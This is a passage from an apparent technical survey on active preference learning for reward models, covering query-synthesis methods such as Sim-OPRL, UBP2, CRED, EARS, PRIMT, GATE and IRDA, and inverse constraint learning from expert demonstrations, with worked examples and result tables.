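3. Run each policy ten times in the simulator. From different policies, pick the two trajectories for which the predicted preference varies most across the reward models.
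4. Ask an expert which of the two is better, retrain the reward models and repeat.

Like Information Directed Reward Learning, this limits the questions to policies that could still turn out to be the best. Let $R_i$ be the reward according to model $i$, and let $\bar R$ be the average over the reward models. Let $u_R$ and $u_T$ be the largest differences between any two reward models and any two dynamics models. The policies that generate queries and the policy that the agent finally follows are then

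$$\pi_i = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[R_i - \lambda_T u_T\big], \qquad \hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\bar R - \lambda_R u_R - \lambda_T u_T\big],$$

where the designer chooses the constants $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_T$.

An expert's answer can reduce uncertainty about the reward but not about the dynamics. A doctor's preference, for example, reveals how good an outcome is, but not how likely a drug is to produce it. During questioning, uncertainty about the reward is therefore a reason to ask about a policy, while uncertainty about the dynamics is a reason to leave it out.

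Suppose a learner has three treatment plans to choose from:

| Plan | Predicted reward | Penalty for uncertain dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6 under every reward model | 0 |
| Gentle | 4 under some models, 10 under others | 0 |
| Experimental | 12 under every reward model | 9 |

After the penalty, the experimental plan is worth 3, so it is never the best and Sim-OPRL doesn't ask about it. The gentle plan is best under the reward models that rate it at 10, and the standard plan is best under the others, so Sim-OPRL asks the expert to compare those two. The algorithm is optimistic in that a plan is worth asking about if even one plausible reward model rates it highest. If treatment had to begin before the expert answered, the learner would be pessimistic about the reward as well and would choose the standard plan, because the gentle one might be worth only 4.

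Pace and colleagues tested the dynamics penalty in a small star-shaped environment. Performance fell when they left it out of either the final policy or query generation. However, the penalty keeps queries close to the recorded data. Sim-OPRL avoids states that its dynamics models cannot predict, while ReQueST's novelty queries target unfamiliar states. If no patient in the records ever received a double dose, Sim-OPRL will probably never generate a query about one or produce a final policy that prescribes one. This caution suits a hospital, but it makes the method a poor way to learn what people think of situations outside the records.

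### What the answers can and cannot fix

Pace and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the final policy falls short of the best possible one by at most the sum of two terms. The first comes from errors in the dynamics. It shrinks with more recorded data, but it is large if the recordings contain little of what the best policy would do. The second comes from errors in the reward and shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of answers.

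If the expert compares recorded trajectories instead of simulated ones, the second term has an extra factor, which is large when the recordings contain little information about how the best policy compares with others. Sim-OPRL removes this factor because it can simulate the relevant policies. It still learns the dynamics from the recordings, so the first term is the same for both methods. The proof assumes that the model classes contain the true reward and dynamics, and that training finds the best fit, which nobody can guarantee for neural networks.

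The quality of the simulator also affects how many questions the learner needs. Let $\epsilon$ be the shortfall the designer will accept, and let $\epsilon_T$ be the shortfall that would remain if the learner knew the true reward. The number of answers needed grows in proportion to $1/(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2$. If the designer accepts a shortfall of 20 points and the simulator accounts for 10 of them, the errors in the reward may cost another 10. If a worse simulator accounts for 15, only 5 are left, and the learner needs four times as many answers. (The simulator's share is not an absolute floor, since errors in the reward and the dynamics occasionally cancel out.)

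Pace and colleagues counted how many preferences each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over six runs.

| Environment | Recorded pairs, random | Recorded pairs, most uncertain | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-shaped environment | 32 | 30 | 4 |
| Grid world | 105 | 66 | 49 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 |
| Simulated running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 |

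In a simulation of patients with sepsis, Sim-OPRL needed 225 preferences, while selecting the most uncertain recorded pairs needed 642. Sim-OPRL thus needed about two thirds fewer preferences than uncertainty-based selection for sepsis, and about a quarter fewer in the grid world and the maze. Pace and colleagues also tried a method that could run its candidate policies in the true environment. It needed only 75 preferences for sepsis, which gives a rough idea of how many more are needed when the simulator is imperfect.

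The true reward supplied the answers in all these tests, so the tests don't show whether doctors could judge the simulated patients. If doctors can do this, they could state their preferences without seeing any real patient's records, a practical advantage that Pace and colleagues point out.

### When the agent can collect its own data

If the agent can still act in the environment, it can reduce uncertainty about the dynamics by trying things out. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, therefore treat this uncertainty as a reason to act. Their planner simulates many short sequences of actions and chooses the one that maximises

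$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu_r + \lambda_r\sigma_r + \lambda_d\sigma_d\big) + \gamma^H\big(\mu_q + \lambda_q\sigma_q\big).$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the predicted reward of a step, and $\mu_q$ is the predicted value of everything after the planning horizon $H$. The terms $\sigma_r$, $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_q$, which all have a plus sign, measure how far the ensembles disagree about the reward, the dynamics and the value after $H$. The algorithm adjusts the weights on these three terms during training.

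The difference from Sim-OPRL comes from which data the learner can collect. *RENEW* (2026), a further case, uses people's preferences to repair the dynamics model, so it samples more simulated clips where that model is uncertain.

In UBP2, the labeller sees only behaviour that the agent has carried out, which avoids blurred or impossible clips. But the agent has to enter an uncertain state before anyone can judge it, which ReQueST was designed to avoid. For example, a robot that gets a bonus for unpredictable outcomes may get one for approaching the top of a staircase, where it could fall.

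Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten manipulation tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of simulated robot problems, again with answers computed from the true reward. Its success rate, averaged over training and tasks, was 76.1%. A version without the uncertainty terms or the special rule for choosing queries reached 62.6%, and two methods without a simulator reached about 61%. Because these figures average over all of training, they mainly measure how early an agent succeeds.

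Uncertainty about the reward contributed little to this result. Average success was 75.5% without the reward-uncertainty term, 69.8% without the dynamics term, and 69.3% with an ordinary way of choosing queries. So the planner seems to have helped mostly by improving the agent's knowledge of how its environment behaves.

However, the rule for choosing queries oddly depends on the order of the clips, because it adds the ensemble's average predicted preference for the first clip to the standard deviation of those predictions. If three reward models predict 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, the score is 0.65 + 0.52 = 1.17. Reversing the clips lowers the score to 0.35 + 0.52 = 0.87. That is below the 0.95 for a pair on which all three models predict 0.95, even though comparing that pair would provide almost no evidence about which model is right. The rule still beat selection by disagreement and by entropy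 on the harder tasks where Nabail and colleagues compared them. Favoring clips that the models rate highly may have helped more than measuring uncertainty.

### Choosing a map that separates two rewards

All these methods keep the environment fixed, which can make it impossible to tell different rewards apart by the behaviour they produce. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) introduces a method called CRED that adds a search over environments.

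Suppose a delivery robot tries to keep its route short and may also need to avoid grass. The penalty for a route is its length plus $w$ times the length of the part on grass, both in hundreds of metres. The robot has not learned whether $w$ is 0.5, so that grass hardly matters, or 3. On map 1, the road and a path through the park are about equally long. Map 2 is the same, except that a closed bridge makes the road longer.

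| Map and route | Length | Grass | Cost if $w = 0.5$ | Cost if $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, road | 4 | 0 | **4** | **4** |
| Map 1, park | 3.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| Map 2, road | 6 | 0 | 6 | **6** |
| Map 2, park | 3.5 | 2 | **4.5** | 9.5 |

The best route for each map and each value of $w$ is in bold. On map 1, the road is best under both rewards, so a query comparing each reward's best route would show the same route twice and have zero information gain. On map 2, the park is best when $w$ is 0.5 and the road is best when $w$ is 3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the person picks the park with probability 0.82 if $w$ is 0.5 and 0.03 if $w$ is 3. If the two values start out equally likely, the answer gives 0.54 bits of information.

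Like the question about overnight flights in Mindermann and colleagues' example, this one matters only if the robot may later work somewhere other than map 1.

CRED uses two nested searches. The inner one generates the pair of trajectories for a given environment:

1. Draw many sets of reward weights from the posterior and keep a few that differ strongly from each other.
2. For each set, find the trajectory that would be best if those weights were correct.
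3. Compute the information gain of every pair of these trajectories and return the best pair.

The outer search looks for the environment whose best pair has the highest information gain. It cannot follow gradients, because a small change to a map may leave the best routes unchanged or suddenly replace them. CRED therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the environments tried so far. The model predicts the information gain of untried environments and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The search next tries an environment where the prediction is high or very uncertain.

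The main drawback is the amount of computation. With 10 sets of weights and 20 candidate maps, a single question requires solving 200 planning problems. Large environments also have too many parts to vary separately, so for a grid of 225 squares, Tung and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on example maps and searched over its much shorter codes.

### Tests of environment design

Tung and colleagues first tested CRED with ten simulated users on grid maps and street networks. They used the reward learned from training maps to guide a robot on new maps. The table shows how much less reward the robot earned on the new maps than a robot guided by the true reward.

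| Source of the queries | Grid maps | Street networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random trajectories | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Policy for the average of the plausible rewards, with some random actions | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| The same policy in designed environments | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Best trajectories for sampled rewards, fixed environment | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| CRED | 0.70% | 0.01% |

CRED also found the true reward within 15 questions, while random trajectories sometimes failed to find it and otherwise took about 25. Neither of CRED's two parts helped much alone. On street networks, each part alone did worse than random trajectories, although the losses were small throughout and CRED's advantage there was not statistically significant.

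Random trajectories make strong queries because they don't have to be the best under any reward, or even reach the goal, so they can differ in ways that sensible routes do not. On map 1, a random trajectory might go through the park. Comparing it with the road would then give 0.21 bits, even though the road is the best route under both values of $w$.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to three tasks. A spacecraft had to land in varying wind, a robot arm had to carry coffee over a table without passing above electronics, and a delivery robot had to choose streets by their surface. The correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 respectively. To check whether searching for environments helped, Tung and colleagues also tested the same number of randomly chosen environments. These did worse than CRED, except on the street task, where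 random trajectories in random environments were competitive.

In a user study of CRED, 25 participants each answered six questions per task and method, with the routes drawn as arrows on a picture of the scene. On the street task, the median correlation with the true reward was 0.78 for CRED, 0.57 for random trajectories in random environments and 0.38 for the average-reward policy. On the coffee task it was 0.97, 0.75 and 0.51, though the difference between CRED and random trajectories was not significant. Participants also rated CRED's comparisons the easiest to judge, with a median of 6 out of 7 against 4.5 for random trajectories.

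This is better evidence about people than any simulated labeller provides, but the experimenters told participants what to prefer, such as avoiding asphalt roads. The study therefore shows that people can convey an assigned preference in six answers, but not that their own preferences stay the same when the map changes, as CRED assumes. For example, a person who objects to grass in a city park may not mind it on a farm.

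CRED also relies on hand-built simulators and a known list of relevant features. Adding grass to a simulated street is easy if the simulator already models how grass affects a robot. A simulator learned from recordings of paved streets would have to extrapolate to grass, so a query set in the redesigned street could show something impossible.

### Synthesis against selection from a pool

The starting state is the easiest part of an environment to vary. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, use it in a method for tuning model-predictive controllers. Engineers usually give such a controller an objective with adjustable weights, and it can take a lot of trial and error to find weights that produce the desired behaviour. El Hasnaouy and colleagues learn the objective from comparisons instead. Each round of their query synthesis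 has four steps:

1. Pick the starting state that is farthest from all those used so far.
2. Run the current learned controller from that state.
3. Run another controller from the same state, drawn at random from a collection that includes earlier learned versions.
4. Ask which trajectory is better, retrain, and add the new controller to the collection.

Both trajectories must start from the same state, because otherwise one that begins at the target would win no matter how hard the other controller's task was.

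They compared this with selection from a pool of 280 ready-made pairs. The pool method multiplies the uncertainty of the predicted preference by a measure of diversity, which includes the distance between the two trajectories in a pair. This makes the method less likely to select nearly identical pairs, which would score highly on uncertainty alone.

In the test, the controller had to bring three masses connected by springs to rest. A fixed rule stood in for the human and selected the trajectory that settled sooner or, in a tie, the one with the smaller maximum force. Each method began with 20 labelled pairs and added 20 more. Both learned better controllers than random selection did. The next table compares these controllers, from 200 starting states, with one trained on all 300 pairs.

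| | Pool selection | Query synthesis | All 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average settling time (steps) | 8.48 | 9.55 | 8.86 |
| Longest settling time (steps) | 13 | 19 | 17 |
| Preferred to the controller trained on all pairs | 101 of 200 | 98 of 200 | – |
| Of these, by settling sooner | 66 | 37 | – |

The two methods were preferred about equally often. But most of query synthesis's wins came from the tie-break, which favored using less force, and its controller was slower on average. El Hasnaouy and colleagues note that the method has no exploration term and can get stuck. It chooses only the starting state to be informative, and compares the current controller with a random rival even when the outcome is obvious.

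The pool also suited the test well because its trajectories started from the same range of states that the final controller had to handle. ReQueST had no advantage under such conditions either. The count of 20 questions also understates how many a real person would have to answer. In every round, the procedure trained two candidate controllers and used their measured settling times to choose between them. El Hasnaouy and colleagues point out that a real person would have to make this choice through an additional comparison each round.

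## Language models that write the hypothetical cases

Tung and colleagues needed people to supply a simulator and a list of relevant features in order to design informative environments. A large language model can draft the list of features from a short description of the task. Its training text covers epidemics, medical emergencies and traffic accidents, so it may suggest considerations missing from the learner's recordings. Researchers have used language models to choose the features that describe a hypothetical case, to edit robot trajectories and to question people in ordinary language.

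### Imagined trajectories without a simulator

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method that learns a reward function without collecting trajectories from the environment. The designer provides a brief task description and Python code that describes what the agent can observe.

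EARS begins with a scripted conversation between two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They list objectives that people might have, drop those that cannot be measured from the observations, and write a Python function for each of the rest. For lockdown rules in a pandemic, the resulting features might include the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules. The model also estimates a range for each feature's total over a trajectory. For example, if strictness lies between 0 and 1 at every step, its total over 192 steps lies between 0 and 192.

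An imagined trajectory is a list of such totals, each drawn at random from its range. It contains no states or actions, so EARS can generate large numbers of them with very little computation and select the most uncertain pair for labeling. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect this to make them easier to compare, but did not test it. The reward function is a weighted sum of the features, and the labels determine the weights.

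EARS can measure uncertainty by the variance of an ensemble's predictions, or by a rule that assumes the labeller makes no mistakes. The rule considers every set of weights $w$ that fits the answers so far. For two trajectories with feature totals $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$, it computes the smallest and largest possible difference in reward:

$$\ell = \min_w\, w \cdot (\Phi_1 - \Phi_2), \qquad u = \max_w\, w \cdot (\Phi_1 - \Phi_2).$$

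If $\ell$ is negative and $u$ is positive, some consistent reward functions rank the first trajectory higher and others rank the second higher. The pair is then contested, and its score is $u - \ell$. If all consistent reward functions rank the two trajectories in the same order, the score is zero.

Suppose a lockdown plan loses one point for each critical case per thousand people and $w$ points for each week of lockdown, and the answers so far show that $w$ is between 0.5 and 2. In each pair below, plan A has fewer critical cases and a longer lockdown than plan B. The last column assumes all values of $w$ in this range are equally likely.

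| Critical cases avoided by A | Extra weeks under A | A's reward minus B's | EARS score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | −6 to 3 | 9 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 to 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 39 | 20 | −1 to 29 | 30 | 0.21 |

The answer to the top row would show whether $w$ is above or below 1. In the middle row, the difference varies by 15 points, but plan A always wins, so the question would be pointless. The rule gives the bottom row the highest score, which is a weakness, because plan B wins only if $w$ is above 1.95, so the likely answer would rule out very little.

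### How well EARS works

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS in simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, with two true reward functions for each. They used the true and learned rewards to rank 500 trajectories from the simulator and measured how well the rankings agreed. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

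An alternative is to have a language model write the reward function directly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with no description of the objective, with one that a careful stakeholder could plausibly write, and with a much more detailed one based on the true reward's code. For an insulin reward that prioritises health, the scores were 0.16, 0.27 and 0.21 respectively, so even the detailed description hardly helped. EARS reached 0.74 with 2,000 simulated preferences. When the insulin reward prioritised cost, direct prompting worked well with either description (0.79 and 0.84), slightly better than EARS (0.71).

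A language model can also label the pairs, using a written description of the objective. The next table compares the results of this version of EARS with those of direct prompting from the same description, both averaged over three runs.

| True reward | Prompting, plausible description | EARS, plausible description | Prompting, detailed description | EARS, detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
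| Pandemic: few critical cases, mild and stable rules | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: health | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed, safe gaps, smooth driving | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The other pandemic reward also penalises tightening the rules when few people are infected. With the detailed description, EARS scored 0.32 on it and direct prompting scored about zero. EARS did clearly worse than prompting on the traffic reward that balances several goals when it had only the plausible description. Elsewhere, the language model seems to have been better at applying a description to specific cases than at turning it into a formula, although the conversation about features may also have helped. EARS needs many more calls to the language model to achieve this gain, since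 it takes a majority vote of three for every label.

EARS also did well against two neural networks trained on preferences between real trajectories. It needed far fewer labels than a network that processed every step, and it usually matched or beat one that received only totals. However, processing every step is hard when an insulin trajectory has 5,760 of them. Both networks also used raw observations rather than the designed features, so the comparison does not show that imagined trajectories are as informative as real ones described by the same features.

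The simulated labeller may have inflated EARS's results in this comparison and in the tests with 2,000 preferences. The true reward scores real steps, and an imagined trajectory has none, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues labelled the imagined pairs using a function fitted to predict the true ranking from feature totals. They fitted it to the same 500 trajectories that they used to evaluate EARS, so the labels could have given the learner information about the test. This does not affect the results in the table, where a language model supplied the labels.

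EARS needed the designed features. When it drew imagined trajectories from the raw observations instead, its scores on the two pandemic rewards fell from 0.73 and 0.94 to about zero or below. On the insulin rewards, they fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. The raw observations include many variables irrelevant to the objective, and the search for uncertainty used up questions on them. Leaving out a relevant feature would be harder to notice. If the conversation never produces a feature for school closures, no imagined trajectory can vary them separately, so no answer can reveal how much people care about them.

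The experiments used no human labels. EARS draws each total independently, so an imagined pandemic may combine no restrictions with almost no illness. It is unknown whether people can judge such impossible cases sensibly. But independent totals make it easier to learn how much each factor matters, because strict rules and high infection rates tend to occur together in real records.

### Edits that isolate a reason

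EARS reduces a trajectory to totals, so the labeller cannot see when anything happened. *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to produce complete robot trajectories. Models also supply all the preferences. GPT-4o judges each pair twice, once from the recorded numbers and once from selected images, and weighted rules combine the two judgements.

Early in training a robot moves almost at random, so it is hard to say which of two trajectories is better. Before training starts, PRIMT therefore has the language model plan the task in three to five phases and write code for each phase. Running the code with different starting positions and settings produces 200 trajectories. In some, the robot arm approaches a button and misses it, but even these are easy to tell apart from aimless movement. Wang and colleagues mix the generated trajectories with the robot's own and select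 pairs by ensemble disagreement, without assuming that the generated ones are good.

During training, PRIMT also creates counterfactual trajectories, which show how a trajectory would have looked if one detail had been different. Whenever the labelling models clearly prefer one trajectory to another, it does the following:

1. The language model identifies the steps that seem to explain the preference.
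2. It makes one of these steps slightly worse, for example by adding a short hesitation before the robot grips a cube. The rest stays the same, apart from light smoothing of two or three steps on either side.
3. The language model compares the original with the edited version, and PRIMT keeps the edit only if the original wins.

A preference between two long trajectories does not show which steps made the difference. An edited pair narrows this down, and PRIMT adds a loss that uses the information. Let $s^*_t$ be the original state at step $t$, $s^{\mathrm{cf}}_t$ the state in the edited version and $E$ the set of edited steps. The extra loss is

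$$\sum_{t \in E} \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,r(s^{\mathrm{cf}}_t) - r(s^*_t)}\big) + \sum_{t \notin E} \big(r(s^*_t) - r(s^{\mathrm{cf}}_t)\big)^2.$$

The first sum pushes the reward for the original step above the reward for the edited one. The second keeps the rewards equal everywhere else.

If the two versions differ at exactly one step, the first sum equals the Bradley-Terry loss for the pair, because the rewards of the identical steps cancel. The second sum is then zero, so the extra loss only gives the edited pair more weight. When several steps change, as they do after smoothing, the extra loss also assigns the preference to the edited step and not to its neighbours.

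Wang and colleagues tested PRIMT on eight simulated tasks, with five runs each. It beat all the other methods that relied on models for labels. It was competitive with a learner whose labels came from the true reward, and beat it on two tasks. They also tested PRIMT with parts removed on two of the eight tasks, opening a door and picking up an object. Without the generated starting trajectories, learning was slower at first but ended at a similar level. Final performance was much lower when they removed the counterfactual edits or the extra loss.

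They also measured how closely the learned reward followed the true reward from step to step. The table gives $R^2$ for five manipulation tasks. A value of 1 is a perfect fit, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse.

| Task | PRIMT | Edits without the extra loss | No edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Pick up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
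| Stack cubes | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 |
| Press a button | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Open a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 |

The full method gave the best fit on all five tasks. Without the extra loss, the edits made the fit worse on two of them, so adding counterfactual trajectories as ordinary comparisons does not reliably help.

On a real robot arm, PRIMT lifted a block in seven of ten attempts and stacked one in six of ten. An earlier method with model-generated labels lifted the block in four attempts and stacked it in two. With so few attempts, chance could explain either difference. Calls to GPT-4o cost about $80 to $124 per task on average, depending on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues estimate that 20,000 human labels would cost $1,000 to $2,000.

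PRIMT saves human effort by removing people, so its experiments show only that the edits help a learner recover a benchmark's reward, not a person's preferences. The same model writes the edits, checks them and helps label everything else, so it may repeat its own mistakes. PRIMT also discards any edit that the model does not judge to be worse than the original. Some discarded edits could be useful, because a change that makes no difference shows that a detail is unimportant. If a designer showed these pairs to a person, someone who doesn't mind a hesitation before the robot grips a cup could correct a reward model that penalises it.

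### Edge cases in ordinary language

Li, Tamkin and colleagues had already tested model-written questions on people. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), they introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model questions a user and then predicts the user's judgements from the transcript. They prompted GPT-4 to ask one of three kinds of question:

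- Edge cases, such as whether an email address with a plus sign in it should be valid.
- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user enjoys articles about health.
- Open-ended questions, such as what the user's hobbies are and why they appeal.

The edge cases are a form of query synthesis, but they use no reward model or world model. GPT-4 receives a topic description and the conversation so far, with an instruction to write a case that is informative and easy to answer.

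The study had 388 participants and covered three topics: which articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Participants spent up to five minutes either answering GPT-4's questions or writing a paragraph about their preferences, and then judged a set of new cases. For the article topic, two further groups instead labelled existing articles, chosen either at random or for variety.

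In six of ten comparisons, GPT-4 made better predictions after asking the user questions than after reading the user's paragraph. The count rose to seven when Li and colleagues also considered how quickly the predictions improved. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the paragraph on all three topics, though the study was too small to establish this for the moral topic. For email addresses, only asking about edge cases was significantly better than asking nothing. Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

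One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A learner that relied on the written rule would have rejected that address. Showing people concrete cases is therefore useful even when they can state a rule, since the rule may cover only the examples they had in mind.

In the conference version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for open-ended questions than for edge cases. They report that open-ended questions did significantly better than existing methods for articles and email addresses, and about as well for the moral questions. Asking about a hypothetical case is therefore not always best. One answer about someone's hobbies can inform predictions about many articles, so it may reveal much more than a judgement on one invented article.

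GATE also has no explicit measure of uncertainty. It prompts the model for an informative question but doesn't check whether the answer would change the model's predictions. Li and colleagues suggested combining the generated questions with measures of uncertainty or disagreement from active learning. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) move in this direction by treating the choice of clarifying questions as Bayesian experimental design, where a good question is one whose answer narrows down the possible solutions.

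### Asking people what they had in mind

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a later system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA), that tests a language model's guesses about a person's reasons. The user first explains whether a few varied trajectories show, for example, respectful behaviour. The model then guesses which features the user relied on and suggests others to consider, and the user responds to both.

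Next, IRDA asks about the trajectory on which the language model is least certain. If the model gives "respectful" a probability of $p$ and "disrespectful" a probability of $q$, the uncertainty is $1 - |p - q|$. Like predictive entropy, this score can favour cases that the user simply finds borderline. The language model writes the hypotheses, but the trajectories come from an existing pool.

Blair and colleagues tested IRDA in two studies with 30 people in total. In one, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples among other agents' orchards behaved respectfully. In the other, nine people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car. The table shows how accurately each method predicted their judgements.

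| Method | Respectful behaviour | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68% | 65% |
| The same without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| A small neural network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respectful behaviour give equal weight to both labels, so guessing would score 50%. IRDA used four examples per person in the first study and six in the second, while the networks trained on 30 labels per person. IRDA did better than the networks only in the first study, where participants used 12 different features to judge respect and only one pair relied on exactly the same set. People agreed more about the car dilemmas in the second study, and there 30 plain labels worked better than a conversation. Both studies used GPT-3.5, so a current model might narrow that gap.

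The dialogue may also change the preferences it is meant to discover. Several participants revised their idea of respect after reading the model's suggestions. Blair and colleagues see this as a benefit, because people often form preferences about unfamiliar situations only when they think about them. But participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so if it had changed their views, the version without the reflective part was at a disadvantage because it lacked the discussion that had shaped their labels. Li and colleagues had looked for a similar effect by comparing people who answered GPT-4's questions with people who wrote a paragraph, and found no shift in their judgements.

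In a study from *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), responses to a model's questions seemed to vary more between users than between tasks. Three participants then used the system for three more days. After the first three sessions, it built a profile of how each of them preferred to be asked. Three people are too few to show whether such profiles lead to better answers.

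## Finding the boundaries of learned costs and constraints

Most of the questions so far have concerned how much people like a behaviour, but a learner with a separate cost model can also ask where the safety limits are. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

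where $c$ is the cost of a step and $d$ is the limit. Many small errors in the reward usually lead to a slightly worse route. If the cost model misses one hazard, though, the limit has no effect there, and the agent will drive straight through whenever that saves time.

Accuracy figures rarely reveal such a gap. If one recorded step in 1,000 is unsafe, a cost model that labels every step safe is right 99.9% of the time. Average uncertainty can hide the gap too. Suppose a cost model gives 99 steps of a trajectory no chance of being unsafe and the remaining step a 50% chance. The average predictive entropy is 0.01 bits per step. In a second trajectory, each of the 100 steps has a 0.2% chance of being unsafe, for an average of 0.02 bits. A search that ranks trajectories by average entropy would pick the second, even though its chance of containing a violation is only 18% (if the steps are independent),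 compared with 50% for the first.

### Cheaper routes that an expert avoided

Careful people leave few examples of unsafe behaviour, but their detours are informative. Inverse constraint learning infers hidden limits from the demonstrations of an expert who respects them. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the learner knows what the expert is trying to minimise, such as the length of the path. (This path cost is separate from the safety cost $c$.) If a cheaper path existed and the expert passed it over, it probably breaks a constraint that the learner doesn't know about. Their algorithm has four steps:

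1. Take a demonstration that an expert carried out safely and as cheaply as possible.
2. Sample cheaper trajectories with the same start and goal that obey the known dynamics and control limits. The sampler starts from one such trajectory, changes it by a random amount in a random direction, and repeats.
3. Treat every sampled trajectory as unsafe.
4. Divide the space into cells and look for a set of unsafe cells that fits both kinds of trajectory.

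If $O(z)$ is 1 for an unsafe cell and 0 for a safe one, the last step requires

$$\sum_{z \in \text{demonstration}} O(z) = 0, \qquad \sum_{z \in \text{cheaper trajectory}} O(z) \ge 1.$$

In the small grid below, a move to a neighbouring cell costs 1, or 1.41 diagonally.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | | expert | expert | |
| Middle | start | ? | ? | goal |
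| Bottom | | | | |

The expert's route costs 3.83. The only lower-cost route runs straight through the two cells with question marks and costs 3, so at least one of those cells must be unsafe. In a second demonstration, the expert goes straight down column 3 from top to bottom, so the middle cell of that column is safe. The unsafe cell must therefore be the middle cell of column 2, which no demonstration enters.

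The outside information comes from the expert's choice of route, and the synthetic lower-cost trajectories make its implications explicit. No person labels these trajectories, and no robot runs them. Chou and colleagues measured how much they add on a 25-cell grid with a U-shaped hazard, where about 34 million unsafe sets are initially possible.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrations | Sets that also fit the cheaper trajectories |
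|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

No further demonstration could distinguish the last three sets. To prove that a cell is unsafe, the algorithm needs a lower-cost trajectory on which every other cell is safe. A path through the middle of a pond also crosses the edge, so it cannot show whether the middle is unsafe. Chou and colleagues prove that the method can prove only the outer layer of a hazard unsafe, no thicker than the distance the agent can move in one step. Long straight walls are harder still, because a path along the wall is already the shortest and no lower-cost path exists to compare it with.

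### When the demonstrator was merely wasteful

If nothing blocked the middle row of the small grid and the driver took the upper route out of habit, the algorithm would still report a safe cell as a proven hazard.

A designer who knows how far from optimal the demonstrator can be may correct for this. If the demonstration's path cost $C$ is at most a fraction $\delta$ above the best possible, only trajectories whose cost is below $C/(1+\delta)$ are certainly unsafe. The straight route still counts as unsafe with $\delta = 0.1$, where the threshold is 3.48, but not with $\delta = 0.3$, where it is 2.94. The larger allowance removes the false hazard, but it would also have removed a real one.

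Chou and colleagues tried a softer rule on demonstrations from people steering a simulated car. They treated routes with a cost below 90% of the demonstration's as certainly unsafe, and between 90% and 100% the probability that a route was unsafe fell steadily to zero. The resulting map had the largest error of any in their experiments.

### Better-than-expert behaviour in a learned simulator

The 2018 algorithm needs exact equations of motion. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, learn the dynamics from the expert's own recordings. Their method, CF-KKT, takes a short stretch of a demonstration, adds random changes to the expert's actions, and predicts the outcome in the learned simulator. It then computes the advantage over the expert's original actions,

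$$A = G_{\text{changed}} - G_{\text{expert}}, \qquad G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_{H-1} + \gamma^{H} V,$$

where $r_0, r_1, \dots$ are the predicted rewards of the $H$ steps in the stretch, and $V$ is an estimate of all the reward that follows. Including $V$ prevents a quick gain from counting if it leads to a dead end. When $A$ is positive, CF-KKT treats the changed stretch as unsafe and trains a neural network to give it a high average constraint value. A second training signal comes from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, equations that describe how a constraint holds an optimal solution back from earning more.

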